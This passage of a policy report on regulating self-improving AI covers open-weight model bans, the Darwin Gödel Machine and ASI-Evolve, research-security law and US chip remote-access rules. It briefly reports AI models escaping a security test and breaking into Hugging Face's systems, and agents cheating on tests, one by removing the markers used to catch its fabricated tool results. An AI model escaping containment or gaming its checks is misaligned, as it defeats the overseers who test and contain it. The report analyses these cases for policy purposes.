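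Bans on government use raise fewer legal difficulties, since a government can choose what it buys. Texas and New York banned DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025, and the No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced that year, would keep Chinese models out of federal agencies. Such rules also influence contractors, who may prefer to use one model for all their customers. They do not apply to students, or to start-ups with no government business.

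Much of the worry behind these measures is about data flowing to China. The China specialist Samm Sacks argues, according to Semafor, that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, regardless of who made the model. Server ownership matters to a bank protecting its customers' records, but a self-improvement loop is no safer on an American server than on a Chinese one.

Officials can issue warnings without a new law. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating companies, now works at OpenAI. After K3's launch, he wrote that the White House may create "large amounts of regulatory risk" for companies that use Chinese open-weight models, according to The Week's *China’s ‘open-weight’ models might be the future*. it-daily's *Debate on Open-Weight Models* and CEPA, a policy institute, present this as a recommendation, but the remark reads at least partly as a prediction.

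Such a warning works by making buyers cautious. A bank's compliance department reads that a model may contain a back door, or that rules may follow, and picks another supplier. Warnings are quick to issue because nobody has to prove the back door or pass a ban, but they are also easy for a competitor to exploit. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) objects that the government's own complaints concern fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips, not the openness of the weights.

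Congress has also tried to offer companies an alternative. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would direct the Commerce Department to support the use of American open models. The bill would also publicise the risks of models from foreign adversaries. It passed a House subcommittee on September 1, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), published by Evans's office. Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), a commentary in Chinese state media, describes the bill as a sign of anxiety about China's rise. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans urged President Trump in November to back cheap American models.

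If this succeeded, fewer American companies would depend on Chinese weights. It would do nothing to stop self-improvement abroad, because the team in Jakarta could use an American open model just as well. The one gain for a regulator is that it would have authority over an American developer before the developer publishes its weights.

### Who would obey a ban

The usual objection to a ban is that it would stop only people who obey the law. A coalition of 200 smaller technology companies told officials that restrictions would weaken American start-ups without stopping the spread of the models. In *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, Uko (2026) also expects an outright ban to be nearly impossible to enforce once people can download the weights.

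K3 is so large that most use of it would probably be visible, contrary to the assumption behind the objection. If 1,000 American teams wanted to use it and 900 had to rent access because they lacked the hardware, a ban on hosting would apply to the few companies supplying all 900. Some teams would turn to providers abroad, but many would settle for another model. Imperfect enforcement can greatly reduce use, as it does with pirated films. A hosting ban would work less well for a model with 30 billion parameters, which runs on a single chip.

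The other 100 teams matter more for a self-improvement rule because they have their own machines, and any team determined to run a forbidden loop would try to get its own too. A hosting ban would therefore reduce overall use without preventing every dangerous loop. It would also barely slow the leading American laboratories, which have better models of their own.

Bans can also reduce safety. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack code. According to Uren, the company instead ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. Uren opposes an outright ban partly for this reason.

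Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* recommends a course between banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks, starting with better evidence about what they can do. Gathering evidence before imposing restrictions seems sounder than the reverse. The K3 assessment took a week and gave defenders some idea of what to expect, even though nobody stopped the release.

### Beijing's doubts about open release

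China's leaders publicly support open models. At a conference in Shanghai the day after K3's launch, Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" (Scientific American, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). He also promised AI cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new international organisation (Chatham House, *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3*, 2026). Free weights make that offer more attractive.

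Open weights help Chinese companies too. Zhipu's director of product, Zixuan Li, said in late 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models". *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the approach to Huawei's in telecommunications: a company gives the weights away, sells services around them, and gains customers who depend on it.

Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026), however, that as open models approach the cyber and biological risks of Anthropic's Mythos, China may find them "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form". By July, China's commerce ministry was reportedly talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls on weights. Trivium China, a research firm, thinks Beijing is trying to balance the competitiveness of its models, their security risks and its own control over them.

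The ministry could add the weights of models above some level of capability to China's list of technologies that need an export licence. China added recommendation algorithms to that list in 2020, while Washington was pressing TikTok's owner to sell the app. But a file that anyone in China can download will soon be abroad, so an effective control would have to end open publication within China too. Thousands of Chinese companies and universities build on openly published weights, which is probably Beijing's strongest reason to hesitate.

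Companies may restrict their models before the state tells them to. Alibaba already withholds the weights of its best Qwen models, and MiniMax delayed releasing the weights of M2.7. Epoch AI lists K3's predecessor, K2.6, as having no restrictions on use, but Moonshot now wants an agreement with large providers of K3. Moonshot also reportedly plans to list its shares in Hong Kong, and shareholders may object to giving away its main product.

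China could therefore do more than the United States to slow the supply of strong open weights, by stopping a few companies from publishing them. Its reasons would have little to do with American limits on self-improvement. Even then, Chinese laboratories could keep running self-improvement loops in private, and American or European developers could keep publishing open models.

A halt would not affect K3 itself either. Beijing could have Chinese sites delete the files, but people in many countries had already downloaded them. If no one published a better open model, those copies would fall further behind the best closed models every month. But anyone with a copy and enough chips can build practice tasks, as DeepSeek does, and train the model further on them.

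## Self-improving agents built by cross-border research teams

Someone with a copy of K3 can also download software for running a self-improvement loop. Academic teams have published some of the best-known examples, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, from Canada and Japan, and ASI-Evolve, from Shanghai. Most national rules on self-improvement would not apply to either team. Governments have tightened research-security rules, but these mostly concern who a researcher's partners are rather than what the research does.

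### How the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can supply such proofs for a practical AI agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with an exam. Their agent is a language model with a scaffold of code around it. It edits the scaffold and then attempts a set of programming tasks. The main experiment worked like this:

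1. An archive starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and view or overwrite files.
2. The program picks two agents from the archive as parents.
3. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
4. The parent edits its own code to make that improvement, which produces a child.
5. The child attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest children attempt another 140.
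6. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The program chooses parents at random, but some agents are likelier choices than others. An agent's chance is proportional to this weight:

*w* = *s* × *h*, where *s* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) and *h* = 1 / (1 + *n*)

Here *α* is the share of tasks the agent solves and *n* is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so the program is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. This keeps the search from concentrating on the current best agent. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents.

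After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A good programmer might have made the same changes. For example, the agent learned to replace a few lines instead of a whole file, and to try a problem several times and have a model choose the best answer.

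Zhang and colleagues also ran weaker versions of the method on SWE-bench:

| Version | Best score |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% |
| No archive, so each agent builds on the latest one | 23% |
| Archive, but the starting agent makes every change | 39% |
| Full method | 50% |

The 39% result is the most useful for judging whether this is RSI. The starting agent produced 19 of the 30 points of improvement without getting better at making changes. The other 11 points suggest that agents did become better at improving themselves, but part of that difference may come from extra spending, since the full run cost about $22,000 and each weaker version about $10,000.

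The improved scaffold also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it raised the SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5%, although on Polyglot the gain after switching models was only about one point. The scaffold is ordinary code, so anyone can copy it and use it with a newer model.

Each agent ran in an isolated environment with a time limit, had limited network access and could not alter the host computer. The archive kept every change for people to inspect. The team found no malicious behaviour, but one agent cheated in a side experiment. The task was to stop models from inventing the results of tools they had never run, and the agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the team used to detect the inventions. Isolation protects the host computer but does not stop this kind of cheating. Zhang and colleagues also warn users, in the notes to their published code, that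 model-written code may behave destructively.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* appeared at ICLR, a major AI conference, in 2026, and by then other teams were extending the method. A survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a system from a university in Saudi Arabia that estimates how promising an agent is from how well its descendants perform. In the original system, agents could not edit the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a later system, Hyperagents, makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too. Zhang built Hyperagents with researchers at Meta, so a US rule could have applied to part of that team. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that worked on the original project, has since opened a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

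### What ASI-Evolve automates

The Darwin Gödel Machine never changes a model's weights. Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Evolve*, automated research on how to train models in the first place. Their system works on three components: the architecture of the network, the training data and the training algorithm. Each round has four stages:

1. **Learn.** The system retrieves ideas from a store of human research and results from its own earlier experiments.
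2. **Design.** A language model writes a new program and explains the reason for it.
3. **Experiment.** The system runs the program, stops obviously flawed attempts early, and calculates a score.
4. **Analyse.** A model reads the full logs and writes a short report for later rounds to use.

In the architecture experiment, the system started with about 150 notes from 100 papers. It searched for improvements on DeltaNet, a human-designed network that processes long texts with less computation than the standard design. Over 1,773 rounds, it generated 1,350 candidates and trained small models to test them. In models of about 340 million parameters, 105 of the candidates still beat DeltaNet. The team then picked five to train at 1.3 billion parameters.

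| Component | Human baseline | Best result from ASI-Evolve |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture (average of 14 tests) | 51.04% | 52.01% |
| Training data (average of 18 tests) | 40.17% | 44.13% |
| Training algorithm (2024 AIME mathematics contest) | 20.00% | 31.67% |

Mamba2, a recent human design, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points, and the architecture gain is nearly three times that. The gain is still less than one point, and differences this small can depend on chance in training.

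For the data experiment, the system designed ways to clean 672 billion tokens of text, and the team trained models with three billion parameters on the results. Four multiple-choice tests account for almost nine-tenths of the net gain. The model trained on the original text had scored within a few points of random guessing on all four. The cleaned text may therefore have taught the new model both more facts and how to answer multiple-choice questions.

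In the algorithm experiment, 300 rounds produced ten methods that beat the baseline on a small model. Three of them brought significant gains on a larger model in every field tested. The contest in the table has 30 problems, so the gain there amounts to three or four more correct answers.

The system depended heavily on earlier human work. Roughly half of its architectures derived from the store of papers, and only 6.6% of the 105 successful ones came from ideas the team classed as novel. The system's own experiments informed 44.8% of the successful architectures, compared with 38.2% of all architectures, which suggests that it was learning from them.

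None of this work took a frontier laboratory's compute. The architecture and data experiments add up to about 6 × 10^22 operations, estimated at six operations per parameter per token and assuming the team trained all the comparison models itself. The Berkeley student's 64 chips could do that many in a month.

ASI-Evolve did not produce its own successor, because the models it trained never took over the research. But the remaining step looks small. In one comparison, the loop ran on Qwen3-32B, a downloadable Alibaba model, and the team tested the new training algorithms on Qwen3-14B. Another team could use the loop to retrain the model that runs it, then check whether the new version designs better experiments. If that team used an automatic score to choose which version to keep, the loop would meet both conditions of the narrow rule, which covers loops that change a general-purpose model's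 weights and choose the next version without a person.

### A Chinese ladder of self-improvement

In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, including some at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, published a roadmap titled *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes the roadmap's five levels. At level 1, AI carries out upgrades that people designed. At level 2, it finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. At levels 3 and 4, it decides what to learn next and how to adapt after release. At level 5, it can redesign the improvement process itself.

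The researchers sorted 491 papers into levels. They put 75.4% at the first two levels and 5.9%, about 29 papers, at level 5. Going by the level descriptions, the Darwin Gödel Machine is around level 2 and Hyperagents is closer to level 5.

However, the levels would be a poor basis for a law. People can still set a level 5 system's goals, protect its tests and veto its releases, in which case it would fall outside the strict definition of RSI in Newsom's recommendations. The levels also do not measure a system's speed or capability, so a weak agent that edits its own improvement procedure could rank above a frontier laboratory's far more dangerous pipeline.

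### Whose rule would have applied

The team that built the Darwin Gödel Machine is very similar to the hypothetical Toronto–Tokyo team in the earlier comparison of US bills. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes the project as a collaboration with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver. Four of the five authors list that university and the Vector Institute in Toronto as affiliations, and three list Sakana AI.

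| | Darwin Gödel Machine | ASI-Evolve |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' institutions | Canada and Japan | China (all in Shanghai) |
| Models used | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and o3-mini, all from the US | GPT-5-mini from the US and Qwen3 from China |
| Computers | US companies' online services for the models, other resources partly from Canadian governments | AI chips for training models of up to 14 billion parameters |
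| Published | Paper and code, with full logs promised | Paper and code |

Researchers in Vancouver and at Sakana AI in Tokyo built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-improving agent that came out in May 2025. Neither Canada nor Japan had a rule that restricted it at the time. Canada's proposed AI law had lapsed that January, and Japan's new AI law set out principles without penalties. If Canada had banned self-improving agents, the Vancouver researchers would have had to stop, but Sakana AI could have continued the work in Tokyo.

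The United States had more leverage over the project than the authors' affiliations suggest. The team bought its model calls from Anthropic and OpenAI, so a US rule requiring those companies to cut off self-modifying agents could have interrupted the work. Today the same team could switch to K3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. ASI-Evolve gives some evidence that the switch would work. Xu and colleagues ran the system on a geometry puzzle with GPT-5-mini and with Qwen3-32B, and it reached similar scores with both.

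China was the only country with direct authority over the ASI-Evolve team. Its 2023 rules on research ethics require expert review of some highly autonomous decision-making systems, but only where safety or health is at stake. A search for better network designs hardly fits that description. The United States could have tried to withhold chips or GPT-5-mini, but it could not have withheld resources that were already public, such as Nvidia's collection of web text and the papers in the system's store of ideas.

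### What US export rules exempt

US export controls cover knowledge as well as goods, but they largely exempt open science. The fundamental research exclusion dates to a 1985 directive by President Reagan. Technology or software that results from research is now outside the export rules if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions on doing so. A sponsor may briefly delay publication to protect its own secrets or a patent, but the work loses the exclusion if the sponsor can veto publication.

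The exclusion covers the results of research but not everything that goes into it. If Anthropic lent a university unpublished code that was subject to export controls, the university could not freely pass it on just because it planned to publish a paper. Export controls also still apply to chips, whatever the purpose of the experiment.

Under the deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Permanent residents and refugees are exempt. A company that designs advanced chips may therefore need a licence before showing certain files to a Chinese engineer who is in California on a work visa.

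Most ordinary training code is not on the list of controlled technology, so this rule has had little effect on AI research. If the government added autonomous training methods to that list, a San Francisco laboratory with secret methods would need licences for some of its own staff. MacroPolo, a research group, found that 38% of leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Many will have since become permanent residents or citizens, but the licensing burden could still be heavy.

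A Berkeley team that planned to publish the same methods would need no licence. The exclusion would therefore exempt the team whose work spreads most easily while restricting the one that keeps its work secret. This suits a self-improvement rule poorly, but narrowing the exclusion would mean restricting publication, which raises free-speech problems. The deemed-export rule would also leave an all-American team free to run any self-improvement loop, because the rule controls the sharing of knowledge and not the training.

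### Rules that depend on the partner

Research-security rules mostly work through funding. Scientists who apply for US federal grants must disclose their other research support and foreign appointments, and a 2022 law bars members of certain foreign talent-recruitment programmes from receiving awards. Universities must separately report foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a year. CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities* reports that the State Department is cracking down on universities that take money from organisations on US government watch lists.

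These duties would not have applied to the Darwin Gödel Machine, because its funding came from Canadian public bodies, a private donor and Schmidt Futures, a US philanthropy. Even an American co-author with a federal grant would mainly have had to disclose the collaboration with Japan, a US ally.

In 2026 US agencies moved from requiring disclosure of foreign research ties towards prohibiting some of them. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the foundation, a major funder of university research, is replacing case-by-case approval with a full ban on work with restricted entities and their employees. The Pentagon ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding, according to *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026). *Moolenaar*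 (2026), from the House Select Committee on the CCP, reports that more than 80 collaborations ended as a result. The committee, chaired by Representative John Moolenaar, studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

Moolenaar's SAFE Research Act, which is unrelated to the SAFE AI Act, would write a broader ban into law. It would deny federal science funding to researchers who had worked in the previous five years with people at institutions tied to China or other named adversaries, and co-authorship would count as working together. The House included it in the defence bill it passed in September 2025, but Congress dropped it from the final version that December.

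By October 2026 the committee was promoting another bill, the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act. Either measure could pass as part of the next defence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Like the other pending bills, both measures will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first.

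Canada's policy comes closest to covering the Darwin Gödel Machine. Since 2024 its federal research councils have refused grants in sensitive fields, including AI, if a researcher on the grant has ties to any of about 100 listed institutions, most of them Chinese. One of those councils funded the project, but the policy does not target partners like Sakana AI. A grant to build a harmless translation tool with a listed Chinese university could be refused under the policy, while a grant for the self-rewriting agent would not be.

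Britain screens many foreign researchers by nationality before they may work in sensitive subjects, and its government can block transfers of university technology. The EU's controls on dual-use technology exempt basic research and information in the public domain. China's export-control law covers Chinese citizens' transfers of controlled technology to foreigners, so Beijing could also restrict joint work. None of these rules targets autonomous training, though any of them could keep a particular person out of a project.

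### Sanctions and the conferences

AI researchers usually publish at conferences, which have to follow the law of the country where the organisers are based. In March 2026 NeurIPS, one of the largest, announced it could not review or publish papers from sanctioned institutions. It linked to a search tool that covered far more organisations than the law required it to exclude, including major Chinese technology companies. The China Association for Science and Technology, a state-backed body, said it would stop paying for Chinese scholars to attend. NeurIPS then apologised, blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and limited the rule to a much narrower sanctions list.

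The episode resembled one in 2019, when the engineering society IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers and reversed the decision within days. In both cases, organisers excluded more people than they had to because they were unsure of the law. A self-improvement rule with vague definitions could have the same effect, especially if a conference feared penalties for accepting a paper like *ASI-Evolve*. Exclusion would mainly deprive research teams of expert criticism. It would do little to suppress their work, because they usually post their papers and code online.

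### How much the two countries work together

Papers with authors in both the United States and China are a small part of AI research. *Wired* found 141 among the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS in 2025, or 2.7%, down from 3.0% (134 of 4,497) a year earlier. Stanford's *AI Index 2023*, which covers AI publications much more broadly, found that US–China collaborations roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1% in 2021. They still outnumbered collaborations between any other two countries.

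These papers tend to be influential. In a 2024 study in *Scientific Reports*, Bedoor AlShebli and colleagues analysed five million AI papers by more than 350,000 scientists. They matched joint US–China papers with similar papers from only one of the two countries and found that the joint papers had more impact. Matching does not completely rule out that this is because the best researchers are also the ones who find partners abroad.

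The effect of restricting collaboration is harder to measure, and the best evidence comes from other fields. Ruixue Jia and colleagues studied more than 113,000 US life scientists using publications from 2010 to 2021. After the US government began investigating scientists' ties to China in 2018, those who had worked with Chinese partners became less productive than those who had worked with partners elsewhere, especially when Jia's team took citations into account.

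Philippe Aghion and colleagues made a similar comparison in China and found that researchers who had previously worked with Americans went on to publish lower-quality papers than those who had worked with Europeans. Someone who wants to slow Chinese science could count that as a success. If the restrictions hurt both countries, these two studies do not show which one lost more.

Scientists who had not been accused of anything were also afraid. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities and found that 61% had thought about leaving the country. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the true share may be lower. A scientist who moved to Shanghai would take far more knowledge than a joint paper contains.

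### Whether the limits protect more than they cost

Some strong evidence supports the security case. In 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP counted about 1,400 papers from the previous two years that had both Pentagon funding and Chinese partners. More than half involved organisations linked to China's defence research and industry. The committee's *How to Stop China’s Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026) also bases its argument for tougher rules on enforcement cases and inspectors' findings. Taxpayers can reasonably complain if their money helps a foreign military.

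A count of papers does not measure harm, since anyone in Beijing can read a published paper. Collaborators gain the knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run stable. That knowledge matters most when the work is secret or the partner lacks experience, and less for projects like these two, which publish working code. Barring the Vancouver team from working with researchers in Shanghai would not have stopped anyone there from downloading the Darwin Gödel Machine's code.

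The limits therefore make the most sense for unpublished work at leading laboratories. Lifland and colleagues' argument that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones depends partly on Chinese companies not learning the laboratories' secrets in other ways. Good security at five laboratories would do much more to prevent that than a ban on co-authorship at hundreds of universities.

Broad bans also make safety research harder. The National Science Foundation's ban depends on a partner's employer, so it could cover a study of how to catch cheating agents as easily as a study of how to build agents. DeepSeek's engineers saw agents cheat on their tests, and the Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes the same problem. Each team could learn from how the other caught the cheating. Researchers who have worked together would also find it easier to agree on measurements that both governments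 trust.

Congress could exempt published safety research from a ban on collaboration. The exemption would be useful, but officials would struggle to define it because some safety research also helps people build self-improving agents. For example, a test that reliably shows whether a change has improved an agent would help a regulator detect self-improvement, but it is also what the Darwin Gödel Machine and MiniMax's scaffold loop most need to run without people.

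## Renting computers abroad: the US remote-access rule and customer checks

A team can run a self-improvement loop on rented chips. The Berkeley student in the earlier examples rents 64 of them in Malaysia. Chinese companies rent far more in the same region because the United States does not let them buy the best chips. The US government long treated such rentals as legal, but a rule in force since November 19, 2026 restricts them for companies from China and some other countries. The rule hardly affects the student, but it matters a good deal to Alibaba and Moonshot.

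### How Alibaba came to rent through Megaspeed

Several companies are usually involved in renting out a chip. Nvidia sells chips to a server maker, which builds them into machines. A cloud company buys the machines, often with borrowed money, and installs them in a building whose owner supplies power and cooling. It then rents them out, directly or through a reseller. The customer's engineers log in over the internet, upload code and data, start the training and download the finished weights, so only files cross the border.

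Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, worked with Alibaba in this way. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) describes internal records, reviewed by Reuters, of about $13.3 billion in deals during 2024 and 2025. The total includes contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it does not measure how much computing anyone received. According to the records, Alibaba's Singapore unit, Apex Enterprise Solutions, paid billions in refundable deposits and signed agreements for systems built on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, with capacity reserved through 2028. A deposit that large can work like a loan, because it helps buy the machines the customer will later use. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) adds that US export controls barred the sale of this hardware to China without a licence.

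More companies stood between Apex and the chips. Cheong and Liang (2026) report in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* that Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets and that its Singapore office showed no signs of activity when a reporter visited in October 2025. Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian units had about $300 million in cloud contracts with each other. The Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, reportedly ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a YTL group data centre in Johor. YTL Power denies helping China obtain the chips and says it follows Malaysian law and US trade controls (SoyaCincau, *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs*, 2026).

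*DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Speedmatrix also rented 18 megawatts of capacity from another landlord, DayOne. That could power some 10,000 Blackwell chips, at about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the rest of the server.

The US government accuses Megaspeed of diverting chips into China, which is different from renting them out in Malaysia. On November 23 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and several of its units on the Entity List, and within days DayOne told its lenders it would end the Speedmatrix contracts.

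### What the provider can see

The cloud company knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. It can also measure electricity use and network traffic. Whether it can see more depends on the type of rental. In a managed service, the cloud company runs much of the training software and could read its logs. In a "bare-metal" rental, the customer gets whole machines, installs its own software and can encrypt the disks. Recent Nvidia chips can also keep data encrypted in memory while they work on it, so the cloud company cannot read it.

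In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that providers could use billing and technical data to estimate the size of a training run without opening the customer's files. This method works best when one company deals directly with the customer. As a landlord, DayOne would mostly have seen how much power its tenant used. If Speedmatrix rented machines to its own parent company, its staff may have seen only an internal customer.

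Remote training has drawbacks for the customer too. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* lists limited allocations, slow connections across borders, less freedom to customise the machines and sometimes a queue. These are serious problems for a company that needs tens of thousands of chips at once, but an inconvenience for someone who needs 64.

### What the November rule requires

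In 2009 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, decided that its rules did not cover providing computing power over a network. It repeated that view in 2014 (the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*). A Chinese company therefore needed no US licence to rent chips in Malaysia that it could not have imported. Nvidia told Wccftech that the export rules allowed such cloud services "by design" (*NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*).

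The new rule mostly keeps that position and regulates the chips instead of the service. Its official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), calls AI "super intelligence" regardless of a model's capability, following an executive order that replaced the older term.

Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that this is highly probable. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator may need the licence. Data centres that already served them must obtain one within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The rule is not a ban, because BIS will decide each application on its merits.

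**What counts as significant.** The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's rating is roughly

TPP = trillions of operations per second × the number of bits in each number it processes

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a rating of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s. Data centres count as one if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

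The rule treats a company as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. The same test covers other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia. Apex counts as Chinese because its parent, Alibaba, is based in Hangzhou. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that BIS has applied this test to chip sales since 2023. Data centres must check who owns their customers, directly and indirectly. The test applies to companies, not individuals, so a Chinese citizen working for a laboratory in Toronto would not trigger it. A start-up with Chinese founders would not trigger it either if its headquarters and parent really were in Singapore.

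The US remote-access rule requires no licence for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. This exemption could be hard to enforce because the same chips can also train language models. The rule also seems to leave out data centres in the United States, because it covers exports and transfers abroad.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will rent them. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the seller files reports. BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions and tighter export controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

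The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. That is true of the buildings, but a developer can still do a lot of training below the threshold. At the H100 speed used in the earlier examples, 760 chips would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, but they could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in four to five months and the initial training of V4.1-Flash in less than six.

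A Chinese developer might also rent 700 chips at each of several data centres. That would be a poor way to pre-train a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. It would work better for reinforcement learning, since the developer can run the model on practice problems at one site and send the results to another for training. It is less clear whether BIS would treat sites as linked because a customer moved files between them. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on how chips are added up toward the threshold, and they have until January 19, 2027 to do so.

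### What Moonshot stands to lose

Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said in July that Moonshot had bought servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). A week later, Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that the company wanted more Blackwell chips for a much larger successor to Kimi K3.

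Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least a year if it loses all overseas computing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is the best estimate of how much the rule could slow the company.

Suppose each Moonshot model is four months behind the best closed models at release and falls another month behind every month. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, its best model is between four and ten months behind, or seven on average. If it releases one every twelve months, its best model is between four and sixteen months behind, or ten on average. Anyone who builds on Moonshot's free weights, including the student and the team in Jakarta, would be just as far behind.

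The estimate comes from unnamed sources and assumes a complete loss of access. Moonshot may keep some access, because BIS can grant licences and small sites fall below the threshold. Companies can also find ways to use less computing power. The Business Times reports that the new rule could delay Zhipu's next flagship, a model with about three trillion parameters, into 2027. Zhipu has meanwhile released a 750-billion-parameter model and says its new design lets it match models three or four times as large. Still, a delay of even a few months would affect Chinese open-weight models more than any of the import bans discussed earlier.

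### Plans to check the customers

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control foreign customers' remote access to advanced chips as it controls shipments. The department could then require a licence even if nobody was transferring any chips, whether the data centre was in Virginia or Johor. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but it is not yet law.

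An older plan, which the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, was a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for American cloud companies and their foreign resellers. It would have required them to verify the identity of every foreign customer and collect details such as addresses, payment sources and the account's ultimate owners. Banks make similar checks to prevent money laundering.

The proposal would also have required a provider to tell the department within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer's rental could be used to train a large AI model suited to malicious cyber activity. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had temporarily defined such a model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at peak 16-bit speed. A customer could therefore have reached 10^26 operations with 32,000 H100s in three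 months and stayed outside the definition.

President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the department never issued a final rule. The identity checks could still come back, because they are based on a separate order that Trump signed at the end of his first term.

BIS also tried to use cloud companies as an early warning system. In its *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025, the bureau told them to treat it as a red flag if they were helping companies from most foreign countries train very large closed models. It never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

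One form of customer check survived. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began considering licence applications to sell certain Nvidia and AMD chips to China. Buyers must screen for unauthorised remote users, and applicants must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

### The same rules applied to an American

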